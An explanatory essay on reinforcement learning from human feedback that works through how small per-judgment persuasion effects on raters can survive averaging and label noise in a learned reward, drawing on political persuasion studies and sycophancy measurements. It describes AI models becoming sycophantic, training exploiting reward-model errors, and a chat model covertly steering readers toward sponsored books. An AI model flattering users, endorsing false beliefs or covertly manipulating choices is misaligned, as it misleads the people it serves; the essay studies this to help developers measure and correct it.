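# Why Small Persuasion Effects on Individual Raters Can Still Dominate a Learned Reward

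## How human comparisons become a reward, and the argument from a persuasion ceiling

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their answers. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and developers use it to teach qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm steers the original model toward answers the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it beside supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

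Besides helpfulness, the method can reward anything that sways raters. If an assured tone or a little flattery makes an answer more likely to win, the trained model may become more assured and flattering. Some people expect this effect to stay small because political persuasion experiments find that one message changes one person's mind very little. Whether that inference holds depends on how training uses each choice.

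### From a choice to a score

A rater is a person, or an AI judge standing in for one, who says which of two answers is better. Each choice between two answers to the same prompt is a pairwise comparison. Suppose a user asks whether to buy a used car with 150,000 miles on it. The policy, meaning the model in training viewed as a distribution over possible answers, produces two replies, and the rater picks one. Both replies recommend an inspection and list the same risks, but one is written plainly and the other sounds more assured.

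Much of the rater's judgment is lost at this point. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that raters often mark the strength of their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers then commonly keep only the direction. A rater who slightly prefers the assured reply therefore adds the same label as one who finds it far superior. The preferred answer also only has to seem better than the other one, so both may be wrong. Many teams that can't afford human data use AI feedback instead, and the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public.

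In the best-known early case, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four outputs yields six comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so their 33,000 training prompts produced at least roughly 200,000 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

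A reward model turns such choices into a score for any answer. Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule that makes the chance of A beating B depend only on the difference between their scores. With r(A) and r(B) for the two scores, the rule is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. Adding ten to every score doesn't change any prediction, so a score is not an absolute grade. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, makes the broader point that the reward represents whatever aspects of an answer the rater uses, on the kinds of prompts in the data. If raters use tone, the score will reflect tone.

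Turned around, the formula gives the score difference that corresponds to any observed preference. If A wins with probability p, then

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. I use it as the unit for reward differences from here on. A shift from 50% to 53% raises the log-odds by ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) also works out this case. A 73 to 27 preference gives about 1.0.

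| Share of comparisons that A wins | Reward difference in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 53% | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 73% | 0.99 |
| 90% | 2.20 |

The conversion from win rate to reward is nonlinear. Raising a response's win rate from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to its reward advantage, but raising it from 90% to 93% adds 0.39. A limit on persuasion in percentage points therefore allows different changes in reward depending on the starting win rate.

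Training penalizes the reward model on each comparison by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual winner. Over many similar comparisons, the total penalty is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual frequency. If confident-sounding replies beat equally good plain ones 53% of the time, the best prediction is 53%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.12.

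The reward model can find such a pattern even though it has very little data on any single answer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts reward datasets with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 1.7 million comparisons cover 130 models, so each model appears in many comparisons. A typical reward dataset with N answers has about N/2 comparisons, so each answer appears in only one, and the reward model has to score it from features it shares with other answers. An assured tone may occur in thousands of answers, and the reward model in effect pools the evidence from all of them.

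### From a score to a trained model

In the last stage, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters take no part in this stage, so their earlier judgments affect it only through the scores. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage.

Left alone, the algorithm would drift toward odd answers that happen to score well, so developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from its starting point. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler, the name of a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The algorithm then maximizes

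average reward − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added theirs to reduce overoptimization, the tendency of training to exploit the reward model's errors.

Best-of-N is simpler. It draws N answers, scores them all, and keeps the top one, leaving the policy's parameters unchanged. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) treat both techniques as ways to apply optimization pressure, which is how strongly training or selection pushes toward high-scoring answers. A smaller λ or a larger N means more pressure.

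Some popular methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. They still learn from raters' choices, so the persuasion problem remains. The problem largely disappears when a program checks the answer, as with a mathematical proof or a software test, because there is no rater to persuade.

### The argument from a persuasion ceiling

The idea of a persuasion ceiling, an upper limit on how far any message can move one person, comes from research on political messages. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections, gives the inherent difficulty of mass persuasion as one reason for calm. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* found that leading models were only slightly more persuasive than models at most a tenth of their size. For the sake of argument, we can assume the ceiling is three percentage points.

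A feature of an answer is persuasive if it wins choices without making the answer better. Its per-judgment effect is the number of percentage points it adds to the answer's chance of winning one comparison. If the persuasion ceiling holds for raters, this effect never exceeds three points, however skilfully the policy writes. Near an even match, three points add 0.12 to the reward. Differences in quality look much larger. The model that Ouyang and colleagues trained with RLHF won 73.4% of comparisons against a version trained only on human demonstrations, a gap of about 1.0 in log-odds. Matching that gap would take about eight persuasive features, each at the ceiling and with their effects adding in full.

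Disagreement among raters seems to reduce the danger further. Their choices contain a good deal of label noise (choices recorded wrongly or at random, with no preferred direction), which makes a three-point effect hard to detect. Raters also hold different opinions, so an appeal that pleases one may annoy another.

The argument from a persuasion ceiling is attractive because the ceiling depends on people and does not rise with the policy's ability. Most fears about optimization involve a search that finds ever better exploits. If human susceptibility stops at three points, a stronger search cannot find a more persuasive exploit, and a developer could treat persuasion as a small fixed error and focus on other problems.

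This argument has several weaknesses. The 73.4% is based on raters' choices, so some of that 1.0 may come from persuasive features. The premise also applies imperfectly to raters, because political experiments measure changes of opinion, whereas a rater can prefer the confident reply without changing any opinion. A flat curve for model size doesn't settle how persuasive a model can become, since *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* reports gains of as much as 51% from post-training, the stage that includes RLHF.

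### The reply in outline

Grant the ceiling anyway. A limit on one judgment still leaves open what training does with 200,000 of them.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk answer the same objection, that a large dataset dilutes bias to nothing, for the possibility that stressful working conditions may change what raters prefer. They argue that averaging removes only errors with no common direction, so a per-judgment bias that points the same way across many comparisons stays in the average at full size. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from affected raters whose preferences have shifted by 15 points. The overall shift is 0.2 × 15, or three points, which again gives the 0.12. More data of the same kind only makes the reward model's estimate of that 0.12 more exact. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present these numbers as illustrations and say that nobody has yet measured the size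 of the effect in actual systems.

Optimization then acts on the average rather than on individual choices. In the car example, raters choose the assured reply 53 times in 100, and a reward model that fits these choices well scores it 0.12 higher every time. Best-of-N with exactly those two candidates therefore always returns the assured reply, even though no rater was moved by more than three points. A KL penalty makes the change more gradual, and the odds shift further toward the assured reply as the penalty weakens.

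In the same example, the ceiling would protect against the bias if the plain reply contained better advice, worth 1.0 in reward. Best-of-N would then return the plain reply every time, despite the 0.12 bias. Whether the ceiling protects in general therefore depends on how large the bias is relative to the quality differences among the answers the policy actually produces.

Shapira and colleagues partly support the ceiling argument. In their analysis, optimization can amplify a bias in the learned reward but not create one, so if the average effect per judgment is zero, there is no bias to amplify. However, their result assumes an idealized reward model with unlimited data. A real reward model can make mistakes that no rater made, and a ceiling on rater persuasion does not limit those mistakes.

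### Three meanings of "dominate"

A bias can dominate by deciding between answers of nearly equal quality. If one reply's content is worth 0.05 more than its rival's, it would win about 51% of comparisons on merit, but a 0.12 advantage in tone gives the rival the higher reward. Even a small bias can have this effect if many comparisons are close. Each of these decisions lowers quality only slightly, but thousands of them in the same direction give the policy a consistent style that nobody chose.

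A bias can also dominate the remaining reward, by supplying most of the score that the policy can still gain. Early in training, better content might offer 1.0 and an assured tone 0.12, so tone makes up about a tenth of the available gain. Later the content is about as good as the policy can make it and might offer only another 0.05. If the policy has not yet adopted the tone, tone now makes up about 70% of what is left, although its own value never changed. (These figures are invented to show the mechanism.)

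The most serious form of domination is divergence, where the learned reward rises while real quality falls. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite synthetic experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which a larger "gold" reward model stood in for true quality. The learned reward kept climbing after the gold score had begun to decline. Those experiments concern errors in learned rewards generally, so they don't show whether a persuasive bias of a few points is enough to cause the decline. It can do so only if the persuasive feature lowers quality. An assured tone on sound advice may not, but sycophancy, which is agreeing with what the user believes or wants to hear even when it is wrong, reduces accuracy whenever the user is mistaken.

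Evidence of tie-breaking is therefore not evidence of divergence, and a ceiling may rule out one without ruling out the other.

### What a judge of the argument has to find out

For a given training signal, seven questions determine whether a persuasion ceiling implies a safe reward. Their order matters because most of the answers are used in the next calculation.

1. How many percentage points does the persuasive feature add to an answer's chance of winning one comparison, with raters like those who supply the labels?
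2. Does the reward model learn that effect, given the label noise in the data?
3. Do raters with different views and tastes cancel it, or do they lean the same way?
4. How much does optimization enlarge it at the KL penalty or the N that the developer actually uses?
5. How large is it beside real differences in quality among the answers the policy can give?
6. Does the trained model show the effect when someone tests for it?
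7. Which corrections reduce it, and what do they cost in quality?

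## Measuring how much persuasion shifts one judgment

The three-point ceiling assumed so far is based on evidence that comes mostly from elections. Political scientists measure how many voters change their choice, or how far people move on an opinion scale, after a campaign or an AI model has tried to persuade them. The effect on a rater's single judgment is a different quantity, so it helps to know what the political experiments measured before using their results as a limit.

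### Campaign contact and advertising

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 existing field experiments on American campaigns. In a typical one, a campaign mails, phones or visits a random group of voters and leaves a comparable group alone, and researchers then compare the two groups' choices. Kalla and Broockman added nine experiments of their own on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election is zero. The pooled averages do differ by setting:

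| Type of contact | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, within two months of voting | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

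The effect in the first row is equivalent to about one extra vote for every 800 voters. Early contact appears more effective when researchers survey people immediately afterwards, although the interval for that estimate excludes zero only if one study is excluded from the pooled analysis. Researchers who surveyed people again later found no remaining effect.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the zero effect to what voters already know. Close to a general election, people know each candidate's party and have heard both sides' arguments in the news, so another leaflet adds little. Ballot measures carry no party label, and campaign contact about them moved about three voters in a hundred. That average is close to the three points assumed here, but one canvassing effort on collective bargaining had an estimated effect of 6.5 points.

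Experiments on political advertising found similar effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign, with 34,000 participants. In each of 29 weeks, a random part of the sample saw one or two campaign advertisements and the rest saw a car-insurance advertisement. Everyone then answered questions about the candidates. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's favorability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved the intended vote by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

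The most useful result for the ceiling argument is how little the effects varied. A small average could hide a few advertisements that work very well, or a few kinds of people on whom they work, but Coppock and colleagues found little difference by party, state, timing or type of advertisement. They estimate that true effects on the vote have a standard deviation of about two points. Professionals made these advertisements to win, so the narrow spread is good evidence that a single political message rarely does much. Even so, if that estimate of the spread is right, an advertisement two standard deviations above the average would move the vote by about 4.7 points. Coppock and colleagues also note that they measured the effect of one additional advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands.

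### Conversations with AI models

Persuasion effects are larger when an AI model does the persuading. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 51% gain from post-training mentioned earlier, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

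Four leading models shifted people's views by 8.6 to 11.8 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably about the same size, had the smallest and largest effects. The larger GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 fell in between. Across all models, however, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with 1.6 more points.

Participants in the static condition only read a 200-word message, which is closer to what raters do, since they mostly read finished text. The conversation moved opinions 2.9 points (41%) more than the message did for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) more for GPT-4.5, so the message alone moved them about seven points. That is more than twice the assumed ceiling, although opinion points and win rates are different units.

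Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. All effects are relative to a chat about a neutral topic. Random members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and had spent about eight paid hours on research. The AI models averaged 13.9 points. After two four-hour coaching sessions, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters returned and moved their partners by 9.7 points.

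The researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 318 human persuaders, and the highest estimate was 9.9 points. Using the best of these persuaders to judge how far people can be moved would have set the upper limit about four points too low.

Volume seems to explain most of the difference. The AI wrote almost 300 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. Limiting the AI to human length and typing speed eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' feeling that their partner had made things up. This matters for rewards because an answer can contain many specific claims, and a rater under time pressure will not check them all.

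### From voters to raters

The number of people who change sides after reading a message depends on how many were close to the dividing line, so a twelve-point shift on an opinion scale does not mean that twelve more people in a hundred switch. If a message pushes everyone two points toward one side, it changes the choice only of people who were within two points of the line. To use invented figures, that may be one person in a hundred in a polarized electorate and ten in a hundred among raters comparing two answers of nearly equal merit. The same push then changes ten times as many choices among the raters, even though they are no more gullible than the voters.

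Persuasion may shift raters more than voters in a general election, because raters have no party label to go by and often judge subjects they have never thought about. The voters in Kalla and Broockman's first row had months to form a view. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge, against 5.4 at the 75th).

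Timing also differs between elections and ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading is reassuring for an election, but a rater chooses minutes after reading, and the choice stays in the training data even if the rater later changes their mind.

Other features point toward smaller effects. The rival answer works as a counter-message, and Kalla and Broockman cite research in which hearing both sides of a debate limits and often removes framing effects. Raters usually have guidelines on what to look for, and they don't spend fifteen minutes talking with a model that is trying to change their minds. Which features matter more is hard to say in general, and probably differs between a medical question and a request for a birthday poem.

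These political experiments all measured people, so if a developer takes labels from an AI judge, we can't use the findings about voters to estimate the most that a confident tone could sway that judge.

### A choice with little at stake

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to a rater's position. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book from a catalog of about 5,500 titles. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better than the others, and by chance alone readers would pick one 20% of the time.

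When a search engine put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. When a chat model listed them first and described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chat model to steer people toward sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. The difference between neutral and persuasive descriptions is 34.4 percentage points, or about 1.5 in log-odds. That is larger than the gap of about 1.0 between Ouyang and colleagues' RLHF model and the version trained only on demonstrations.

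Only 22.3% of participants who faced open persuasion reported any bias. When instructed to hide its intent, the model still got 40.7% to choose a sponsored book, and 14.6% reported bias. Under open persuasion, a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand lowered the share who chose a sponsored book to 55.5%, a drop that Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Participants who could swap their book for a dollar kept it at similar rates in every condition, so they seem to have been content with the books the model steered them toward.

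The last of the 2026 persuasion experiments found a similar result with small donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

These studies make a general three-point limit on human choices hard to defend. But the effects they measured are a poor estimate of the bias in preference data, because in each study the model had instructions to persuade and could adapt to each person's replies. In the book study it also described all the options, and the tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats about the unsponsored books and describing them flatly. A policy can't disparage the rival answer this way in a pairwise comparison, because it writes each answer without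 seeing the other.

### Evidence from preference data and ratings

Sharma and colleagues (2023) made the first well-known measurement directly on human comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a comparison dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, and described the answers by features such as whether they matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression that predicts the winner from these features. Each coefficient is in log-odds, so it estimates how much a feature adds to the reward when the other features stay the same.

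The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

"All else equal" covers only the listed features. An answer that agrees with the user may also be kinder or clearer in ways no feature captured, and agreement is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) addresses this last problem with a new analysis of hh-rlhf and two newer datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, that accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size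 between datasets. The largest differences in favor of validation often came where agreement was appropriate.

Some of the apparent preference for flattery in 2023 was probably raters rewarding correct agreement. A measurement of persuasion therefore has to separate users who are right from users who are wrong. Shapira and colleagues do this by defining a policy as sycophantic to the extent that it endorses false beliefs.

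Controlled studies avoid hidden differences by setting in advance how agreeable the AI will be. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated an agreeing model's answers 9% higher in quality than those of a model that did not simply agree, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. The quality result held in both imagined situations and live chats. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective AI persona an average of 3.66 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The objective persona also scored below the ordinary baseline, so participants may have been marking it down for coldness as much as rewarding the flattery.

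More agreement does not always raise ratings. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested answers at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic", in scenarios about conflicts at work and in personal life. Ratings rose from the critical answers to the neutral or affirming ones, then fell once the answers became openly flattering. A study that compares only a blunt answer with a gushing one could therefore find no effect, even though training would probably lead a model to the middle version that raters like best.

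Converting a rating difference into a per-judgment effect takes another step, because a 9% higher rating is not the same as a nine-point higher win rate. Suppose an agreeing answer scores half a point more on average, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the ratings of the two answers are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the agreeing answer wins about 59% of comparisons. But part of the variation comes from generous people who rate everything highly, and this part cancels out when the same person compares two answers. If removing it leaves a standard deviation of only 0.75 points, the win rate is about 68%. The same half point thus corresponds to a reward difference of 0.38 or 0.76, depending on how much of the variation comes from generosity, which can't be determined from the average rating.

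### The matched-pair test

Measuring choices directly is simpler. In the matched-pair test, raters compare two answers that differ only in the persuasive feature, and the per-judgment effect is how far the persuasive answer's win rate is from 50%.

For the used-car question, a developer starts with the plain reply and writes a second version that changes only the tone, keeping the same recommendation, list of risks, length and layout. The developer does this for several hundred prompts from the data that the reward model will train on. Writing both a mildly and a strongly assured version guards against missing a rise and fall like the one in the five-level study.

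Varying only the persuasiveness of an answer takes some care. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave all its AI versions identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and varied only how each responded to the user's views. It then checked, by analyzing the responses and by asking participants, that the versions had behaved as intended. A test of answer pairs needs the same check, because people who rewrite an answer to sound more confident tend to make it longer too.

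Some persuasive features are hard to separate from an answer's content. Removing "probably" from a reply changes both its tone and its claim, and if the doubt was justified, the new version is worse. In that case the test measures how much raters like a slightly less accurate answer, which may be more important than the effect of tone alone. The developer should record which version is better.

The raters should come from the pool that supplies the training labels and work under the same guidelines and time limits. The two answers in each pair should appear in random order, since some people favor whichever comes first. Distinguishing a 53% win rate from 50% with 80% probability takes about 2,200 independent choices, and estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600. It's better to spread these choices over many pairs than to have many raters judge a few pairs, because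 the aim is to learn about the feature in general.

The win rate then converts to log-odds as before, so 53% gives 0.12. To check this number, the developer can compare each version with the same third answer. If the plain reply beats the third answer 60% of the time and the assured reply beats it 63% of the time, the difference in log-odds is 0.53 − 0.41, again about 0.12. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the direct and indirect measurements should agree. If the direct comparison gives a much larger difference, raters are probably noticing the tone only when they see both versions side by side, which a single score per answer can't represent.

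### Why an average is not a ceiling

Suppose the test covers ten types of prompt. On nine of them the assured version wins 51% of the time, and on health questions it wins 71%. The average is 53%, which looks like the familiar three-point effect, but it only describes a randomly chosen prompt. On health questions the difference in reward is about 0.9, and a policy can learn to sound assured on those questions in particular.

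The political experiments show the same pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found an average effect of 9.4 points across all conditions. They used a statistical method to identify the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, and estimated its effect at 15.9 points. Among people who initially disagreed, the two effects were 15.2 and 26.5 points. Conversations using the most persuasive combination contained about four times as many checkable claims as the average conversation, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

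Targeting persuadable voters worked even in the general elections where the average effect is zero. In a summary of their research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing organization Working America ran early experiments to find groups of voters it could persuade, and how those groups stayed persuadable until election day. In one state, targeting these groups produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition.

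A report on a persuasive feature should therefore give the spread and the largest effect beside the average. The largest effect needs caution because the top result among many noisy ones is partly due to luck. According to *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, the largest positive weekly estimate in the advertising experiments was 0.432 points of favorability, almost nine times the average, yet the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was only 0.07. The same problem arises in a matched-pair test. With 200 pairs, 100 choices on each and no real effect anywhere, the highest win rate for any pair would still be about 64%. The pairs with the largest effects should therefore be tested again with new raters.

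Retesting gives a fair estimate for the most persuasive answer written so far, but a ceiling also has to cover answers that nobody has written yet. To support one, a developer would have to search for stronger answers, for instance by having a capable model rewrite the winners of each round and testing the new versions on fresh raters. Hackenburg and colleagues did something like a single round of this in 2025, when a reward model trained on persuasion picked the best of at least 12 replies. If the effect levels off at five points over several rounds, five points is a reasonable ceiling for that feature and those raters. If it is still rising when the budget runs out, the last measurement is only a lower bound on the ceiling.

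## Working out whether the reward model learns the bias despite label noise

A matched-pair test measures how much a persuasive feature sways raters, but the reward model trains on ordinary comparisons, where the two answers differ in many ways and raters make mistakes. The model usually still learns the bias, because detecting a bias of a few points takes fewer comparisons than one might expect, and random mistakes weaken the bias without removing it.

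### How many comparisons a small bias needs

The 2,200 choices that a matched-pair test needs to tell 53% from 50% come from a short calculation, and the same calculation applies to training data. Suppose the persuasive answer truly wins a share 0.5 + d of n independent comparisons. Chance makes the observed share vary around the true one with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. A statistical test at the usual 5% level counts a result as a real departure from 50% if it lies at least 1.96 standard deviations away. To pass that test 80% of the time (statisticians call this 80% power), the true share has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations out, or 2.80 in all. Setting d equal to 2.80 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives

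n ≈ (1.40 / d)²

| Bias in percentage points | Comparisons needed | Share of a 200,000-comparison dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,200 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 4,900 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 19,600 | 9.8% |

Halving the bias quadruples the number of comparisons the reward model needs to learn it. Even so, learning a one-point bias takes only a tenth of the number of comparisons in Ouyang and colleagues' dataset.

Only comparisons in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it are informative and count toward n. If both replies about the used car sound assured, the tone adds the same amount to both scores and drops out of the difference. When a share q of all answers has the feature and the two answers in a pair are independent draws, the share of informative comparisons is 2q(1 − q). If a tone appears in half of all answers, half the comparisons are informative, but if it appears in 1% of them, only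 about 2% are. Out of 200,000 comparisons, that is about 4,000, enough to detect a three-point bias but not a two-point one.

The requirement is somewhat higher than the table suggests. The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine outputs all come from one rater judging one prompt, so they contain much less information than 36 separate choices. If we count only one comparison for each of Ouyang and colleagues' 33,000 prompts, a three-point bias requires 6.6% of them to be informative. Lopsided pairs also contribute less, because the information a comparison gives about a log-odds effect is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the favorite's chance of winning. That product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one answer wins 90% of the time, so the lopsided pair gives about a third as much information.

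A reward model fits some value for the tone however little data it has, without testing whether the effect is significant. With very little data, that value is mostly chance. With 200 informative comparisons and a true win rate of 53%, the assured reply would lose more often than it won in nearly one dataset out of five, and the reward model would then learn to penalize assurance. With 2,200 comparisons, this would happen in about one dataset out of 400. The threshold is therefore roughly the point at which the direction of the learned bias becomes reliable.

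### What an ideal reward model learns

With unlimited data, chance no longer matters, and the learned reward depends only on what raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues worked out which property of raters' choices decides whether it favors agreement. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and they divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Comparing two agreeing answers can't show whether raters like agreement, so they use only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is an average over all the mixed pairs that the starting policy would produce:

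B = average of ln( P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins) )

Under the Bradley-Terry model, B equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones, so a positive B means the learned reward favors agreement on average.

The average log-odds can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 19 out of 20 agreeing answers each beat a correcting answer 53% of the time, and the twentieth endorses something so plainly wrong that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 50.5% of comparisons overall. But the twentieth has log-odds of −3.9, so the average log-odds, B, is 0.95 × 0.12 − 0.05 × 3.9, or about −0.08, and the average reward is higher for correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues warn more generally that a few mixed pairs that the agreeing answer loses badly can outweigh many that it wins narrowly.

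The negative average only partly supports the ceiling argument because it comes entirely from the one terrible answer. The other 19 agreeing answers score 0.12 higher than the corrections, and a policy can learn to produce those and avoid the twentieth. A developer who estimates B should therefore look at the individual log-odds as well as the average.

Shapira and colleagues give a second result for real choices, which don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The learned reward still favors agreement if B is larger than ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted win rates on mixed pairs, and all win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. For a B of 0.12 and win rates between 10% and 90%, the average error has to be below about 1.1 percentage points, which is a demanding standard for a small bias. If the error is larger, the learned reward may still favor agreement,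 but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. However, they compared whole answers rather than matched pairs, and some of the gap may come from reward models failing to identify the right answer rather than favoring agreement.

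### The objection from label noise

Raters misread questions, get tired and click the wrong button. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 20 to 40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy. A three-point effect looks negligible next to errors on that scale.

To see how much noise matters, suppose that a share e of choices flips at random, whichever answer won. Wang and colleagues write the recorded win rate as (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), where p is the win rate without flips. Rearranged, this is

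recorded win rate = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

Random label flips at rate e multiply each preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e. The preference keeps its direction at any flip rate below 50% and disappears only at 50%, when the labels contain no information. Because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the bias, it increases by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)².

| Flip rate | What remains of a 3-point bias | Informative comparisons needed |
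|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 points | 2,200 |
| 10% | 2.4 points | 3,400 |
| 25% | 1.5 points | 8,700 |
| 40% | 0.6 points | 54,500 |

If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, the bias in the data is half as large, and the reward model needs four times as many comparisons to learn it. If the feature is common, a dataset of 200,000 comparisons is more than enough, even with 40% of the labels flipped.

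This correction applies only if the three-point effect was measured under less noisy conditions than the real labeling. If a developer ran the matched-pair test with the usual raters under the usual time limits, the 53% already reflects the flipped labels, and correcting for them again would understate the bias.

The rate at which raters agree gives a rough estimate of e. Among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors it was 72.6%. If every comparison had a right answer and each rater missed it independently with probability e, two raters would agree in (1 − e)² + e² of cases, which puts e at about 16%. A three-point bias would then shrink to two points and need about 4,800 informative comparisons. Some of the disagreement surely reflects differences of opinion, so the true flip rate is probably lower. Raters who all fall for the same assured tone agree more often because of it, so high agreement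 doesn't show that a dataset is free of bias.

### Noise shrinks quality differences too

Label flips also weaken the signal about quality, and they shrink large log-odds gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose a clearly better answer wins 95% of comparisons, a log-odds gap of 2.94. With 25% of labels flipped, it wins 72.5%, and the gap falls to 0.97. The same flips reduce the three-point bias from 0.12 to 0.06, so the bias rises from about 4% of the quality gap to about 6%.

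This happens because the log-odds curve is nearly straight around 50% and very steep near 0% and 100%. Label noise pulls the 95% win rate down to 72.5%, out of the steep part. Even at flip rates close to 50%, the bias can't exceed 0.03/0.45, or 6.7%, of this quality gap. For a modest gap, where the better answer wins 73% of comparisons, noise only raises the bias from 12% of the gap to 13%.

These figures assume a reward model that fits the recorded win rates exactly, but real ones can be far more confident. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. On the benchmark pairs it ranked in the wrong order, it scored the worse answer 3.8 higher on average, which amounts to 98% confidence in a wrong choice, even though label noise should have compressed the scores.

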